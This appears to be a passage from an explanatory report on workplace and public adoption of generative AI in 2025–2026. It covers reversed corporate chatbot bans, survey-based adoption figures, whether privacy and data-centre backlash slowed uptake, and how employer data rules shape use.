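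Some of the best-known bans didn't last. Eighteen months after restricting ChatGPT, JPMorgan gave 60,000 employees its own assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology. Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after engineers pasted program code into ChatGPT. In June 2026 it gave ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to all its employees in South Korea and to its consumer-devices division worldwide, TechBriefly (2026) reports. Both companies adopted OpenAI's technology on terms that gave them more control over their data.

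Nobody appears to have counted how many bans ended this way, but OODA Loop calls the change common. Two of the early bans were at finance companies, and finance now has the second-highest rate of daily AI use among the industries in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, at 29% of employees compared with 16% overall.

A ban also doesn't stop everyone. Nirschl and colleagues argue that staff will get round a ban by switching to another chatbot that their employer has checked even less, though they didn't test this. Gallup's totals give a rough minimum for how many employees use AI that their employer hasn't arranged. In February 2026, 50% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 41% said their organisation had integrated it, so at least 9% were using it without an official system that they knew of. By August the figures were 53% and 49%, so the minimum fell to 4%. Much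 of this use will have been allowed, and people breaking a ban may not admit it in a survey. But the narrowing gap suggests that employers are catching up with their staff.

### Adoption in late 2026

The best series on American adults is Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), based on the same questions, asked of people aged 18 to 64 every quarter since mid-2024. The U.S. Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use between December 2025 and May 2026 at 17–20%, and Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives the latest figure as 25%.

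European figures are older, with Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) covering businesses only up to 2025. Eurostat first asked individuals about generative AI in 2025, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. In Germany, 37% of firms used AI in 2026, including 73% of the largest, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class*.

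OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products. Alphabet said a month later that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users.

| Who | What counts as use | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| American adults (Pew) | Ever use a chatbot | About a third (2024) | 49% (Feb. 2026) |
| Americans aged 18–64 (Bick and colleagues) | Generative AI for any purpose | 45% (mid-2024) | 62% (spring 2026) |
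| American workers aged 18–64 (Bick and colleagues) | Generative AI for the job | 33% (mid-2024) | 45% (spring 2026) |
| American employees (Gallup) | AI at work, a few times a year or more | 46% (late 2025) | 53% (Aug. 2026) |
| American employees (Gallup) | AI at work, daily | 13% (Feb. 2026) | 16% (Aug. 2026) |
| American businesses (Census Bureau) | Any AI in the past two weeks | 17–20% (Dec. 2025–May 2026) | 25% (late 2026) |
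| People in the EU aged 16–74 (Eurostat) | Generative AI in the past three months | Not asked | 33% (2025) |
| EU businesses with 10 or more staff (Eurostat) | Any AI | 8% (2023) | 20% (2025) |
| ChatGPT, then all OpenAI products | Weekly users | Over 800 million (Oct. 2025) | 1.2 billion (Sept. 2026) |
| Gemini app | Monthly users | 650 million (autumn 2025) | Over 1 billion (Oct. 2026) |

The 25% figure for businesses needs some care because it presumably comes from a reworded survey question. Since 19 October, an executive order has made the Census Bureau ask firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that it was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The odd wording probably didn't distort the figure much, since use had been rising steadily before the change. The survey also has a low response rate, with only about a tenth of firms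 responding (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

Payment data give a much higher share. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate card and payment software company, and firms that choose such a service are probably quicker to buy other software.

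### Surveys that show more people abstaining

One survey does show people turning away from chatbots. TechRadar's *Has the AI novelty worn off?* reports a poll of 1,008 people by its parent company, Future. In a year, the share who never use chatbots rose from about 24% to 30%, and the share who use them several times a day fell from about 20% to 14%. The earlier figures are estimates based on the reported relative changes, a 24% rise and a 31% fall.

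The survey included both readers of Future's publications and other people, and the readers used AI about twice as much. A change in the mix could therefore move the totals, but it could explain the whole fall in heavy use only if nearly all of last year's sample were readers. The reasons people gave don't suggest a growing backlash either. The share citing privacy stayed at 32%, and the share philosophically opposed to AI fell from about 13% to 10%, though some people may have chosen new answers on the list instead, such as environmental impact (11%).

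Other surveys found that AI use is growing. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of American adults who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Apparent declines have proved misleading before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data that seemed to show adoption falling at large firms. Since then, under the broader question, adoption at those firms has risen from about 30% in February 2026 to 41% in October. Future's survey may reflect a real change in some group of people, but the larger surveys make a general decline in AI use very unlikely.

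### What would adoption have been without the backlash?

Opposition to data centres does not seem to have put many people off AI, since growth in adoption barely slowed after that opposition took off in the summer of 2025. In Bick and colleagues' data, the share of adults using generative AI rose by 2.5 percentage points a quarter in the year to summer 2025, and by 2.4 points a quarter in the following nine months. Growth in use at work sped up from 1.0 to 2.6 points a quarter.

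That rules out a large effect but not a moderate one. Over the same months the models improved, employers bought licences and software companies built AI into programs people already used. Any of these changes could have sped up adoption enough to hide a loss from the backlash. To detect any loss, researchers need to compare people exposed to the backlash with similar people who experienced the same changes but not the backlash.

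Imagine two similar banks, one of which restricts chatbots after a leak.

| Bank | Staff using AI before | Staff using AI a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts chatbots | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Doesn't restrict them | 28% | 42% | +14 points |

Chatbot use grew at both banks, but the restriction kept it about eight points lower at the first bank than it would have been, assuming it would otherwise have grown as fast as at the second. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The assumption may be wrong, since a bank may restrict chatbots because it handles more sensitive work, and its staff might have adopted them more slowly anyway.

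Comparisons between regions have the same problem. Americans worry about AI more than most Europeans do and also use it more, but that doesn't show that worry increases use. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the gap in adoption between the United States and Europe to differences in their workforces and mix of firms, and link adoption closely to how firms manage staff and whether they encourage AI use. A fairer test would compare American counties that had a fight over a data centre with similar counties that didn't, though it would miss the effect of national news, which reaches both.

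Comparing age groups is a harder way to test whether the backlash has slowed adoption, because adults under 30 are the most opposed to local data centres and also the most likely to use chatbots. Researchers would have to compare how use changes over time, and growth among young people may slow simply because so many of them already use AI.

Firms probably offer the best chance of measuring the backlash's effect on adoption. Researchers could compare Samsung's staff before and after June 2026 with those of a similar manufacturer that had allowed chatbots all along. A company about to lift a ban could provide a better test by starting with a few offices chosen at random. Italy's 2023 ban came close to such an experiment, but it lasted only about a month, and the researchers were studying productivity rather than adoption.

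So far, the surveys set only a loose upper limit on how many people privacy worries have kept from using chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 51% of adults had never used chatbots, and 60% of those gave lack of interest as a major reason. So at most 40% of non-users, or about 20% of all adults, could have had privacy as a major reason without also giving lack of interest as one. The actual loss from privacy worries must be far smaller, since many of those people had other reasons too, and only about a fifth of all non-users thought they were even somewhat likely to start within a year.

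Firms' own forecasts are another rough guide to the backlash's effect. Lichtenberg reports that business adoption is 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, which puts their forecast at 22.7%. So nothing between the spring and the winter of 2026 held businesses back more than they had expected. But opposition to data centres was already close to its peak when firms made the forecast, and they had worried about leaks for three years, so both may already have lowered their forecast.

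### Other reasons for slow uptake

Most firms that hold back on AI have more practical reasons than the backlash. In May 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis surveyed businesses in its region, which covers Arkansas and parts of six other states, and about a third reported little or no AI use. St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that 38% of these cited a lack of skills, data or technical infrastructure, and 34% thought the tools weren't yet useful to them. If each firm gave only one reason, at most 28% held back because of cost, risk, privacy or anything else.

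In Europe, data protection ranks higher, but still below skills. Among EU firms that had considered AI but don't use it, 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences, 53% data protection and privacy, and only 18% that AI wasn't useful, according to BCCI's *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*. Firms could give several reasons, and the question left out firms that never considered AI, which probably include most of those with no use for it. The privacy figure is still far above the 7% of individual non-users in the EU who gave privacy as their main reason, perhaps partly because companies can be fined for leaking customers' data.

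The benefits are also uncertain, so managers who hear about their competitors' results have little reason to hurry. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on their firm's jobs or productivity in the past three years. The executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

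Cost matters less for individuals. The main chatbots have free versions, and only 5% of non-users in Verasight's poll mentioned cost. It may matter more for small organisations. One non-profit in the St. Louis survey blamed its budget and an older workforce, and Lichtenberg reports that growth in AI use has slowed at establishments with fewer than ten employees.

People also need time to learn. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), based on nearly 14,000 workers in Bick and colleagues' surveys, found that people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users. Age, education and sex explained little of the difference between workers doing similar jobs. If experience matters this much, a ban could slow adoption for some time after it ends because staff start learning later, though some will have practised at home during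 the ban.

Employees also use AI much more often when their managers support it and it fits well with their work. Gallup found that, where employers provide AI, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager actively supports using it did so at least a few times a week, compared with 44% of other employees. Among those who strongly agreed that AI integrates well with their existing systems, 88% used it that often, compared with 55% of the rest. Keen users are more likely to rate their managers and systems highly, so these figures probably overstate both effects, but both gaps are wider than the one for clear policies.

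### Which provider, which tasks and which data

People who keep using AI despite their worries may still change how they use it. Adoption totals don't show a switch of provider, such as a ChatGPT user moving to Claude during the QuitGPT boycott or a bank replacing a public chatbot with its own.

Effects on specific tasks are easier to find. Equitable Growth compared the share of people in each occupation who use AI with the share predicted by standard measures of AI's usefulness. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used it, against a predicted 61%. Use was also unexpectedly low for prescribing treatments and for checking documents for accuracy and compliance. The researchers suggest that privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes may explain the low use.

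However, confidential records can't be the whole explanation. Special education teachers also keep sensitive records about children with disabilities, and 70.9% of them use AI, roughly double the predicted share. The researchers think that people often find unexpected uses for AI when they can decide how to do their own work. Teachers usually have that freedom when they plan lessons, but medical secretaries working in a hospital's records system usually don't, so the difference in AI use may come from how closely employers control the work.

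Company rules mostly concern what staff may enter into AI tools. Of the 103 workers in the Regensburg study whose employers had a policy, 47 had to remove identifying details before entering text, 43 could not enter personal information at all, and 41 could use only documents below a certain level of confidentiality. Only 33 worked somewhere that limited AI to particular departments or groups of staff, which is the only one of these four common rules that could directly reduce the number of users.

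These rules depend on employees knowing what happens to the data, and most of the 224 didn't. On average they correctly answered 36% of the study's questions about how ChatGPT handles data, and 90% wrongly believed its privacy policy guaranteed that their personal information would be anonymised. Some may therefore have typed in details they would otherwise have left out.
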